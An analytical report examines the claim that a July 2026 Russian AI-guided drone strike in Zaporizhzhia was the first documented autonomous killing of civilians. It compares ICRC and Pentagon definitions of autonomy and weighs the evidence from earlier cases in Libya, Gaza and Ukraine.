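# The July 2026 drone strike in Zaporizhzhia and the claim that it was the first documented autonomous killing of civilians

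## What makes a weapon autonomous, and what a claim to be first must specify

On 6 July 2026 a Russian attack drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Seven weeks later The New York Times, citing Ukrainian officials and specialists who had examined the wreckage, reported that Russian operators had sent the drone to the gas station but its onboard software had chosen the object to hit. The drone missed that object and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises the Times account. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system had killed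 civilians.

Bondar's claim covers only documented killings of civilians by Russian drones. News coverage dropped some of these limits. The subheading of CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) called the strike the first time AI-operated equipment had killed anyone, a much broader claim that also covers soldiers and other armies' weapons. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, also left out the operators who chose the gas station.

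Whether any version of the claim is true depends on what "autonomous" means. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss such weapons in Geneva, took up the subject in 2013 and still disagree on a definition. Autonomy is hard to define partly because a weapon can perform some parts of an attack by itself and not others. A cruise missile can fly itself for a thousand kilometres and still hit only the building that an officer picked from a photograph. It therefore helps to ask whether a person or a machine performs each part of an attack.

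### The steps of an attack

An attack on a ground target has roughly seven steps. A person or a machine chooses the area, steers the weapon there, searches for possible targets, recognises one as a certain kind of object (a tank, a radar, a person), selects it to be struck, steers the weapon through its final approach, and sets off the explosive. Soldiers call some version of this sequence the kill chain. Which steps are done by a person and which by a machine varies considerably between types of weapon.

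| Step | Piloted drone | Missile sent to coordinates | Drone with last-mile guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of area | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Navigation | Human | Machine | Human | Usually machine |
| Search | Human, by video | Human, before launch | Human, by video | Machine |
| Recognition | Human | Human, before launch | Human, sometimes with software prompts | Machine |
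| Selection of the target | Human | Human, before launch | Human | Machine |
| Final approach | Human | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Detonation | Human or fuze | Fuze | Fuze | Fuze |

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its camera feed and steers it all the way to the target over a live link, which may run by radio, mobile phone, satellite or fibre-optic cable. Jamming can break a radio link, often in the last stretch of the flight, when the drone drops low. In War on the Rocks, one of the people who revised US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023 gave this weakness as a reason the war in Ukraine had made AI-enabled weapons necessary.

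Last-mile guidance is the modest remedy. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone on it if the video feed cuts out. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, an explosive drone that can wait or search over an area before it dives. A person flew early versions until the final dive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes how these versions could use such guidance to pursue a selected target after losing their data connection.

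The missile does more of its own flying than a drone with last-mile guidance, yet few people would call it autonomous, because a person has already chosen the point it will hit. If the coordinates are wrong and it destroys the wrong house, the error lies with whoever supplied them. The amount of work the machine does is therefore a poor measure of autonomy. A better measure is whether a person or the machine selects the target.

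An autonomous weapon recognizes an object and selects it as the target in a single step. Its software compares sensor data with a stored description and, if the match is close enough, makes that object the target without human confirmation. A person still chooses the area and launches the weapon, so "no human involvement" describes no weapon in use, but that person's role ends before a specific target is selected.

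How much choice that leaves to the machine depends on the size of the area. Operators who release a drone over thirty kilometres of front line leave nearly all of the choice to its software, while those who send it to a single building leave rather little. If the area holds only one possible target, the operators have already chosen the target by choosing the area. According to the Ukrainian account, the operators of the July drone had picked out one gas station, which would have left its software relatively little choice.

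### Two definitions and a case that divides them

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select and apply force to one or more targets without human intervention. A person still activates the weapon, but sensor readings then trigger the strike when they fit a generalised "target profile", such as the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, or its speed and direction. The user cannot know in advance which person or object the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

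The ICRC's definition does not require AI. It includes mines, some loitering munitions, and the automatic guns that protect ships against incoming missiles. It excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined. Last-mile guidance is therefore excluded, however advanced the software.

The American definition reads almost the same. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been removed, but also that the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change does not affect which weapons count as autonomous.

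The Department of Defense also defines a second category, semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to strike only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. A class, such as "any tank of this model," does not qualify. An operator who picks out a formation has selected the target in the Pentagon's sense, even if software then determines which tank in the formation to hit.

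A sensor-fused munition could be autonomous under the ICRC's definition and semi-autonomous under the American directive. These munitions are shells or bombs that release smaller charges over a group of vehicles. Each charge scans the ground below and fires at whatever its sensors register as a vehicle. A gunner who fires one at a tank column that a reconnaissance crew has just found does not know which vehicle will set off which charge, or whether one of them will be a civilian truck that has pulled in behind the column. Sensor-fused munitions therefore fit the ICRC's definition, and the ICRC lists them among existing examples. Under the American directive, the same shot can count as semi-autonomous because the gunner selected the column. The directive includes homing munitions that look for their targets only after launch in the semi-autonomous category, if tactics and procedures make it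 as likely as possible that the sensors will find only the selected group. The wording of the two texts allows this reading, but it is an inference, and a Pentagon lawyer might dispute it.

The article in Just Security extends the tank example. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The commander approved the group as a target, but it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one after they have dispersed, because the directive contains no rule for how narrowly an operator must define a group.

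The two definitions may classify the July strike differently. If operators chose a gas station and software chose an object there, the drone was autonomous by the ICRC's test, since no person had selected the object. Someone using the Pentagon's definition could answer that the objects worth hitting at one particular gas station are a discrete group, that the operators selected this group when they selected the station, and that the drone was therefore semi-autonomous. The answer then depends largely on whether the software would have attacked a similar object elsewhere if the drone had strayed. In the rest of this report, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects its target and applies force to it without further human intervention. Target selection means choosing the particular object or person, not just the site. This definition is closer to the ICRC's, so a reader who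 prefers the Pentagon's categories could accept every fact about the strike and still dispute the label.

The word "can" raises a further difficulty, because a weapon may be able to select targets but never have permission to. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as capable of carrying out a whole mission under a single supervisor, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator makes the final decision on each target. An army can grant or withdraw a weapon's permission to select targets by changing a setting or an order. A manufacturer's brochure can therefore show what a weapon was able to do, but not what it did on a given day. The same problem has complicated the argument over the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, since a UN panel named it in a report on Libya.

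### In the loop, on the loop

Most public argument about these weapons uses different terms. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each strike, which corresponds roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon can strike without approval while a person watches and can stop it. This corresponds roughly to what the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which still counts as autonomous because it can fire without the operator's approval.

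Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not require a human in the loop, though American officials often speak as if it did. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by the news site NOTUS, quotes a Defense Department official who told the site in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revision did not change the approach. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that American diplomats in 2016 described as deliberately flexible. It also allows senior officials to approve weapons that select their own targets, through one review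 before formal development and another before fielding. An assurance from American or Russian officials that a human is in the loop is therefore weak evidence of how a particular weapon works.

The American directive may change. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter that month what would protect American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing or left less room for commanders' judgment. The deadline fell in September, after the strike in Zaporizhzhia, so the 2023 wording is the one to apply to the strike.

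Supervision also requires a connection. The ICRC found that people supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Supervision is easy with a gun mounted on a warship, but no one can supervise a drone that has flown out of radio contact, even if its makers intended someone to. This is why investigators in Ukraine search carefully for antennas.

### Mines, Harpy and Patriot

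If selection without human intervention is the test, machines passed it long before anyone trained a neural network.

The landmine is the simplest case. A soldier buries it and leaves. Its sensor is a pressure plate or a tripwire, its target profile is a certain weight or a tug, and it explodes when anything matches that profile. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons" for this reason. The mechanism determines when the mine explodes and therefore whom it kills. Mines have killed soldiers as well as very large numbers of farmers, herders and children, often years after the war in which they were laid. Mines and other explosives left behind by war still kill or injure thousands of people a year, most of them civilians.

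Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s, is closer to a modern drone. It is designed to destroy air-defence radars. Operators launch it towards an area where they expect to find some, and it circles until it detects a radar signal that fits its profile, then dives on the transmitter without anyone specifying which one to hit. The Just Security article says it was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's technical definition, some thirty years before the present alarm. It is harder to establish whom Harpy has killed. Writers on autonomous weapons generally cite it for its design, without giving the date of an attack or a list of the dead. The people most exposed to it are the crews who work beside military radars.

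The American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer tracks objects on radar and classifies them as aircraft or as particular types of missile. In one mode, the crew must order each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires at whatever the computer has classified as a threat unless someone intervenes, because a salvo of incoming missiles may leave no time for the crew to approve each launch. On 23 March 2003, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew, with very little time, fired on that basis. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to later accounts, the battery was in automatic mode and its computer had classified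 the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

These two incidents are usually paired, but they appear to differ in who selected the target. In the Tornado case, the machine misidentified the aircraft and people selected it as a target, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the deaths. In the F/A-18 case, if the accounts of the mode are right, the machine selected a target that no person had chosen and killed the pilot. Anyone who says that a machine first killed on its own in the 2020s has to explain why that pilot does not count. All three dead were military aircrew, however, so these incidents do not contradict a claim about civilians.

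Past use of autonomous weapons also helps explain why there were so few earlier claims about civilians. According to the ICRC, armed forces have typically aimed these weapons at missiles, radars and warships, which are military by nature, and have mostly used them where no civilians were present. By contrast, whether a fuel tank at a city gas station is a lawful target depends on who uses the fuel, which a camera cannot show.

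### Whether leaving out mines is principled

Mines remain a problem for the claim, because they have killed civilians without a human choosing the target many thousands of times, which is what the July drone supposedly did first. News reports about "the first" autonomous killing do not mention them, and Directive 3000.09 excludes them from its scope without giving a reason.

Legal history partly explains why mines are treated separately from autonomous weapons. States regulated mines first through restrictions and then through the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so mines already had their own rules and specialists when diplomats turned to autonomous weapons. This history doesn't show whether mines and drones differ in any way that matters to a person killed by one.

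On the ICRC's account, the vehicle or the victim triggers an autonomous weapon's strike, and the user does not. A drone that dives on the first object to match its profile is as passive, in this sense, as a mine that goes off under the first foot. The argument that a mine selects no one because it lies still and the victim comes to it therefore doesn't distinguish it from such a drone. Nor does the fact that the soldier who lays a mine knows where it will explode, since the operators in July knew the location to within the grounds of one gas station. They also knew roughly when the strike would happen, which a minelayer does not.

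A better argument for distinguishing drones from mines is that some drones can recognize types of target. A pressure plate cannot tell a soldier from a child. A drone with image-recognition software travels in search of targets, sorts the objects it detects into classes, and attacks only certain classes. It can therefore mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, an error a pressure-plate mine can't make because it doesn't classify anything. The boundary is not exact, since some naval mines detect the sound or magnetic field of a particular class of ship, and at least one American type released a torpedo to chase a submarine. Still, common landmines and drones that find targets by camera differ enough to justify treating them separately.

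The exclusion is therefore sound, provided the claim states what sets the drone apart. Evidence can settle whether these were "the first civilians killed by a mobile weapon whose software recognised and selected a target". But it is false to call the strike "the first time a machine killed civilians whom no human had chosen", because landmines had done that long before. Shorter headlines are more likely to contain the second claim.

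### Questions for each case

Claims that a machine has killed on its own go back to Libya in 2020 and rest on very different kinds of evidence. The same six questions apply to each.

1. Did the machine select the target? The answer has to concern the particular object or person and the particular attack. Proof that a weapon had the ability, or that software steered the last few hundred metres towards something a pilot had marked, does not settle it.

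2. Was there a live link? Without one, no person can have steered the drone or called it off at the end. That alone does not show that software selected anything, because a missile sent to coordinates has no link either. And where a link existed, someone still has to show whether a person was using it.

3. Did anyone die? Several of the best-known reports describe attacks, or hunts, and are silent on casualties.

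4. Were the dead civilians? The Patriot deaths show how much turns on this word. It needs evidence about the people killed, separate from any evidence about the weapon.

5. Did the machine's choice cause the deaths? A drone may select one thing and kill people who were near another, or miss altogether. The useful comparison is with a piloted drone, or a missile, that the same operators might have sent to the same place at the same hour. If that would have killed the same people, the software's part in their deaths is small, even if its part in the attack was large.

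6. Who examined what evidence? Wreckage, recovered data, video, intercepted orders and a manufacturer's advertising differ greatly in what they can prove. It matters too whether the examiners belonged to a party to the war, and whether anyone outside it could check their work.

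## The drones in Libya in 2020 and the UN panel's report

The claim about Libya rests almost entirely on two paragraphs that a panel of UN experts published in March 2021, about a year after the fighting they describe.

In April 2019 armed groups loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a general based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. By the end of the year neither side could advance. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), Haftar's forces controlled the air over most of the country with jets, attack helicopters and large armed drones. The government's forces had Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which are remotely piloted drones. Haftar's forces easily shot these down with Pantsir S-1s, Russian-designed vehicles armed with anti-aircraft guns and missiles.

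Turkey changed the balance after signing a military agreement with Tripoli in November 2019. It sent frigates, anti-aircraft missiles and guns that kept Haftar's aircraft away, along with heavy artillery and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister in Tripoli, Fayez al-Sarraj, announced an offensive called Operation Peace Storm, though the panel's report elsewhere dates its start to 23 March. His forces retook the western coast in April and drove Haftar's troops away from Tripoli by early June. By July the front had moved to the centre of the country, and in October the two sides signed a ceasefire.

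The panel reported that at some point in those months, Tripoli's forces used the Kargu-2 against Haftar's retreating men. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, describes the drone as a quadcopter weighing about 7 kilograms that can fly for half an hour and up to 10 kilometres before it dives on a target and explodes. The Turkish military has had it in service since 2018.

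### What the panel wrote

The panel investigated who was breaking the UN arms embargo on Libya. Much of its 548-page report (S/2021/229) concerns ships, cargo flights and mercenaries. The Kargu-2 passage, in paragraphs 63 and 64, is in a short part on how smuggled weapons had changed the war, where the panel was explaining why Haftar lost in the west. The mode a particular drone had been flying in hardly mattered to that explanation, and supplying the drone broke the embargo regardless.

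Two sentences in paragraph 63 started the later argument. In the first, the panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aerial vehicles "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM ..." and "other loitering munitions".

The unmanned combat aerial vehicles were larger drones such as the TB2, whose crews choose targets by video. Because the panel wrote "or", its sentence would be true even if TB2s had carried out every attack, though the panel probably did not mean that. In paragraph 64 it joined the same two kinds of weapon with "and", and wrote that both had subjected the retreating units to "continual harassment". The panel evidently believed that Kargu-2s took part, but it did not attribute any particular attack to one. The word "remotely" could suggest a person at the controls, but the panel also used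 "remote" for air attacks in general, so it may only mean "from a distance".

In the second sentence, the panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Apart from the label "lethal autonomous weapons systems", this is all the panel wrote about autonomy. A drone that does not need a live link may still have one, and its operator may still use it. "Programmed" is a stronger word than "able", since it suggests that someone had prepared these drones to work offline. But the panel called this a capability, and it never wrote that a drone had attacked anyone while offline.

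A drone programmed to attack offline does not necessarily choose its own target. It might fly to coordinates that its operator had entered, or finish an attack on a truck that the operator had marked. The word "find" does suggest that the drones searched for targets themselves, because soldiers ordinarily say "fire and forget" and the panel added "find". But one verb in a phrase that sounds like a sales slogan is weak evidence that they did.

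When the panel wrote in paragraph 64 that "These suffered significant casualties", it was referring to air-defence vehicles. The sentence before it ends with the Pantsir S-1 systems, and the same sentence goes on to say that "these" suffered even when used "in a passive electro-optical role", which means tracking aircraft by camera with the radar switched off. That description fits an air-defence system but not a soldier. Many readers nevertheless took "these" to mean Haftar's soldiers. James Vincent's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?* (The Verge, 2021), otherwise one of the more careful articles on the subject, makes the same mistake. Some of the vehicles' crews may well have died with them, but the panel gave no number and did not mention any deaths.

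The passage gives no date or place for any Kargu-2 strike and names no unit or victim. News reports usually place the attack in March 2020, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, dates it to 27 March, the day al-Sarraj announced the offensive. The panel wrote only that the attacks on retreating troops came "subsequently". Its table of embargo violations gives 27 May 2020 as the date the panel identified the Kargu-2 in Libya. The drone could have arrived earlier, but nothing in the two paragraphs links it to March.

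### The panel's evidence

Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* (2021) reported that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source. This appears to be a misreading. The footnote that reads "Confidential source" follows a later sentence about a Turkish system that jammed Haftar's drones. The sentences on the Kargu-2 have no source note.

A general footnote, attached to the heading of the whole discussion of how the war had changed, covers them instead. It lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, the panel's own continuing analysis, two published studies of Turkey's intervention, and social media commentary. A reader cannot tell which of these the sentence on programming is based on. The source could have been an officer who watched the drones being prepared, which would be good evidence, or someone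 repeating STM's advertising.

The panel also refers readers to annex 30, a one-page infographic on the Kargu-2. Similar pages cover a howitzer, a rocket launcher and other imported equipment. The panel says these infographics give details and evidence of embargo violations. They are meant to show that a weapon reached Libya and who sent it, not to investigate attacks.

The panel could document an attack in detail when it set out to. For the air strike that killed about thirty cadets at the military academy in Tripoli on 4 January 2020, the report includes a list of the dead with the names blacked out and a technical report by Libyan military engineers, who had collected fragments at the site and identified a Chinese-made laser-guided missile fired from a drone. The panel also used testimony from three crew members, photographs taken on board and a fuel receipt from the port to show that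 a cargo ship, the Bana, had carried Turkish weapons to Tripoli. After explosions killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir in June 2020, the panel acknowledged that its imagery was too poor to identify the munitions. The Kargu-2 passage contains nothing comparable, probably because the panel was not investigating a strike there at all.

The panel complained that Turkey had not given it detailed answers about arms supplies. The public record did not improve later. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) was corrected on 18 May, just before the story broke, but the correction concerned a table row about letters exchanged with Italy. When reporters asked about the drones in June, the United Nations declined to comment, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021). If a panel member has since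 explained the passage in public, participants in the debate have not taken up the explanation. Two years after publication, Bode and Watts still considered it unclear whether anyone had used the drone in an autonomous mode.

### From a paragraph to a first killing

Hardly anyone noticed the report's account of the drones at first. When the report came out in March, Middle East Eye's *UN Libya report* (2021) picked out its most interesting findings, including those on foreign mercenaries, the American security contractor Erik Prince and the disregard for the arms embargo.

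Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare and terrorism affiliated with the University of Maryland, published *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly* (2021) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 20 May. David Hambling, a technology journalist, covered the same passage of the UN panel's report in New Scientist that month. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* (2021), a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits both with first reporting the story.

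Kallenborn wrote that if anyone died in an autonomous attack, it was likely the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon being used to kill. His claim therefore holds only if someone died and the drone was choosing its own targets at the time. New Scientist also used "may" in its headline, and The Verge described the first wave of coverage as tentative.

News stories often left the caveats out of the headline or opening and included them only later. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) first stated as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya, then added "if confirmed". Connecticut Public (2021) ran a story by the American broadcaster NPR under a headline about the first battlefield killing by an autonomous drone, but a few lines down NPR's reporter wrote that the panel had not explicitly said that anyone was killed.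 WRVO (2021), another public station, ran the same text under a different headline.

Other outlets went further. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* (2021) reported that, according to the panel, someone had programmed the drones in "autonomous mode". The article put that phrase in quotation marks, but it appears in neither paragraph and settles a point the panel left open. Reason's *Autonomous 'Slaughterbot' Drones Reportedly Attack Libyans Using Facial Recognition Tech* (2021) added facial recognition, which had appeared in 2020 news reports about the Kargu-2 but not in the panel's account of the fighting. It also quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns against such weapons, as saying "Killer robot proliferation has begun." DroneXL's *First person killed by Turkish killer drone* departed furthest from the panel's account, claiming that the drone chased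 and killed at least one opponent entirely by itself.

Part of this exaggeration came from misreading the sentence about casualties. In the Bulletin article, which BroBible's *For First Time Ever Drones May Have Autonomously Attacked Humans* (2021) quotes at length, Kallenborn inferred from the "significant casualties" that autonomous drones had probably killed people. He told The New York Times that the panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that a drone had harmed someone while acting autonomously. That implication is much weaker because the casualties were Pantsirs.

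Kallenborn was more careful than most of the people who cited him. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he said, "We don’t know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people," but added that it was certainly able to do so. He acknowledged that Libya was not an especially clear example, but thought the attention was useful if it made governments take the subject seriously.

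The case is now used to teach the law of war. In *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an exercise in the ICRC's online casebook, Rešlová asks students to consider an autonomous weapon that "might have been deployed", under a general notice that the facts in such cases may not be proven. New Scientist had helped to start the story about Libya, but in June 2026 its article *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* treated a later test, described by a Ukrainian defence industry figure, as the first killing by autonomous drones.

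### What STM said before and after

STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, had been advertising the drone's autonomy for three years. Bode and Watts collected the company's statements. In a promotional video of April 2018, STM called the Kargu an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" with autonomous and manual modes, and promised that an operator could enter a target's coordinates and the drone would do the rest. The video also appears to show the drone's software picking out a parked pick-up truck, which the drone then hits. Elsewhere, STM wrote that onboard machine learning allowed the drone to respond to fixed or moving targets, and gave "vehicle, person etc." as examples.

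This is decent evidence that the Kargu-2 could recognise objects, but weaker evidence that it could select one to attack. A person may have pressed a button after the software drew a box around a truck and before the drone dived, and there is no reason for an advertisement to emphasise that step.

After the story broke, STM denied that its drone could strike autonomously. In June 2021 its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. The EurAsian Times, citing the same interview, reported that the operator could also call off the attack at any time before impact. A company spokesperson dismissed the panel's information as "speculative, unverified". In July, Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reported the denial, and STM said in a press release that the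 drone used autonomy only for navigation.

The denials are not entirely consistent. Güleryüz also said that STM used its AI to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart, which has little to do with navigation. If the drone can do that, a requirement for human confirmation is what prevents it from attacking autonomously. The public record does not show whether STM made that requirement permanent or a setting that users could change.

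TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* (2021) quotes İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that no such attack was possible because the Turkish Armed Forces had a clear procedure for issuing the final order to strike. That may be true, but the panel had written about the forces of the Tripoli government. Turkish advisers were working with those forces, and Demir's answer leaves open whether Turkish procedure governed every drone those forces launched.

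Bode and Watts conclude that STM probably changed its description of the drone rather than the drone itself. That seems right, since autonomy helped sell the Kargu in 2018 but had become an embarrassment by the summer of 2021. STM had a commercial motive both times, so neither the brochure nor the denial is strong evidence of what happened in Libya.

In July 2025 STM (2025) described a version of the Kargu that homes in on radio signals as "fully autonomous", but reported in the same press release that it had attacked "under operator control" in a field test. A buyer can therefore learn little about who selects the target from the company's use of the word "autonomous". At an arms fair in Istanbul that month, STM (2025) showed a video in which six Kargus detect a mock vehicle and a group of mock soldiers, split up automatically, and dive on both. The product in the video is five years newer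 than the drones in Libya.

### Whether it would have been new

Several specialists thought the excitement was misplaced, whatever had happened in Libya. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that armies had used loitering munitions for years and that several manufacturers already claimed their products could act autonomously. She told The New York Times that Libya was "not really" a groundbreaking moment. According to Middle East Eye (2021), she argued that UN experts had for the first time called such a drone a lethal autonomous weapons system, but that the event itself was not new.

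The panel's table supports her. It lists a Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting munition, among the weapons that reached Tripoli's side. The panel identified it on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2, and named no supplier. It did not record whether anyone launched the Harpy at a target. Still, the older Harpy seems more plainly built to select its own targets than the Kargu-2, the quadcopter that made the headlines.

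Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that people have long disagreed over whether loitering munitions count as autonomous weapons, partly because the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has moved over the decades. Because the panel did not clearly distinguish the two, much of the press repeated the panel's label.

Kallenborn disputed the claim that nothing was new. Older loitering munitions typically home in on radar, which a child walking down the street does not carry, but a drone that recognises people by camera might mistake the child for a soldier. He mentioned a study in which changing a single pixel altered an image-recognition system's output, and said such a system might mistake a farmer's rake for a gun. On this view, the new weapons differ because they can select people by their appearance, which endangers far more people than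 targeting radars does.

Both arguments are sound, but they address different claims. Franke's refutes the claim that Libya saw the first use of an autonomous weapon, but not the narrower claim that it saw the first use of software to select people as targets. The evidence for the narrower claim is even weaker. The panel said that convoys as well as retreating troops were attacked, and the only targets it described as destroyed in this passage were Pantsirs, which are vehicles.

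UNIDIR's commentary offers perhaps the most plausible guess about what the drones could do. They probably had some ability to identify moving objects on video, and possibly to tell people from cars and buildings. They could not weigh one objective against another or apply the law of war, and the people who programmed them for the mission exercised a form of control by doing so. They were "probably not quite killer robots" but not dumb weapons either. A weapon can be autonomous in this report's sense without being able to weigh objectives or apply the law, so UNIDIR's guess is compatible with an autonomous attack but doesn't establish that one took place.

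### The six questions put to Libya

1. Did the machine select the target? It may have, but nobody has shown it. The Kargu-2 could probably recognise vehicles and people, and the panel believed that someone had programmed the drones to work offline. No published evidence shows that a drone in Libya chose a particular truck or soldier.

2. Was there a live link? The Kargu-2 has one, a radio connection to a control station within line of sight. Its operators had some reason not to depend on it. The panel recorded an anti-drone gun, a device that typically jams a drone's radio signals, among the equipment supplied to Haftar's side, and wrote that Russian mercenaries from the Wagner company gave his forces expertise in electronic counter-measures. That is a motive for flying offline, not proof that anyone did. Wreckage would not settle it either. As Kallenborn told The Verge, a Kargu-2 used autonomously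 "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

3. Did anyone die? People certainly died in the offensive. The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 killed any of them.

4. Were the dead civilians? Nothing suggests it. The panel described attacks on retreating troops and military supply convoys. A convoy can have civilian drivers, but the panel mentioned none. Even the boldest version of the Libyan story is about fighters, so it would not contradict a later claim about the first civilians.

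5. Did the machine's choice cause the deaths? There is no identified death to which the question could apply. McDonald noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. And if a Kargu-2 did choose a truck in a fleeing military column, a pilot with a video feed would probably have attacked the same column, though perhaps a different truck.

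6. Who examined what evidence? A UN panel independent of both sides, which is more than most wartime claims can offer. But it drew partly on confidential military sources, did not match any source to the sentence on programming, and published no wreckage analysis, video or flight data that would show how a Kargu-2 had chosen a target. No outsider can check its statement.

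## Claims from Gaza and from Ukraine's side, 2021 to July 2026

About a month after the headlines about Libya, New Scientist reported that the Israeli army had used a drone swarm in Gaza during eleven days of fighting with Hamas in May 2021. The drones in a swarm exchange data and coordinate with one another. Fox News relayed the report in early July and wrote that the swarm had located and attacked Hamas targets and might be the first that any army had used in combat.

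### The Gaza swarm

Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, but a person may still choose the targets. For example, a dozen drones can divide a neighbourhood among themselves and cover the area of any that are lost, while a soldier approves every strike. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, considers the Gaza drones a true swarm that made "collective decisions", but does not specify what the drones decided. It says little is known about the event except that Israel used the swarm, along with missiles and other munitions, to strike "dozens" of targets.

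The drones may mostly have found targets for other weapons. Finding rocket launch sites was the hard part, according to the military news site StrategyPage (2021). Gaza is 41 kilometres long and mostly about ten wide, but it has many yards and alleys where Hamas could hide a launch site and store rockets underground beside it. In the 2014 war Israel had to send in ground troops to look for these sites. It then developed aerial surveillance systems that could detect a launch site and quickly direct artillery, missiles or guided bombs onto it. If the swarm did that job in 2021, a person had a chance to decide before anything was fired.

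Most public information comes from the Israeli side. An officer identified as Mem said the unit worked with Elbit, the drones' manufacturer, to refine the system during the campaign, and called Gaza a trial run for a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. UAS Vision, a drone news site, reported that account and noted that Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, doubted these were the first swarm attacks. The army also called the campaign its "first AI war". In coverage that The Jerusalem Post quoted, the label applied to both drones and supercomputers that searched data for targets.

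None of these accounts attributes a death to the swarm or describes its software as selecting targets, so there is no specific claim to test. Israeli strikes killed more than 200 Palestinians in those eleven days, many of them civilians. If a drone did select its own targets there, it could easily have killed civilians five years before the Zaporizhzhia strike.

### Saker Scout

Claims from Ukraine were more explicit about the machine's role. In September 2023 the defence ministry announced that it had put the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, into service. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ministry of Defense demonstrated Ukrainian drone with artificial intelligence* (2023), its software recognises enemy vehicles, even camouflaged ones, and sends their coordinates to a command post, where people decide what to do, so humans would still select the targets.

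A few weeks later, however, New Scientist reported that Ukraine was using the Saker Scout's autonomous attack mode, according to The Decoder, a German technology site. The magazine considered this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". The Decoder's summary also said that an operator could fly the drone by hand or use it for reconnaissance, and that it could carry three kilograms of explosive and had a range of twelve kilometres. David Hambling, who had covered the Libyan story for New Scientist, wrote in Forbes on 17 October that the developers had confirmed the autonomous strikes. Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, which summarises the Forbes article, adds that the software could identify 64 types of Russian military object and that the drone kept working where the radio was jammed.

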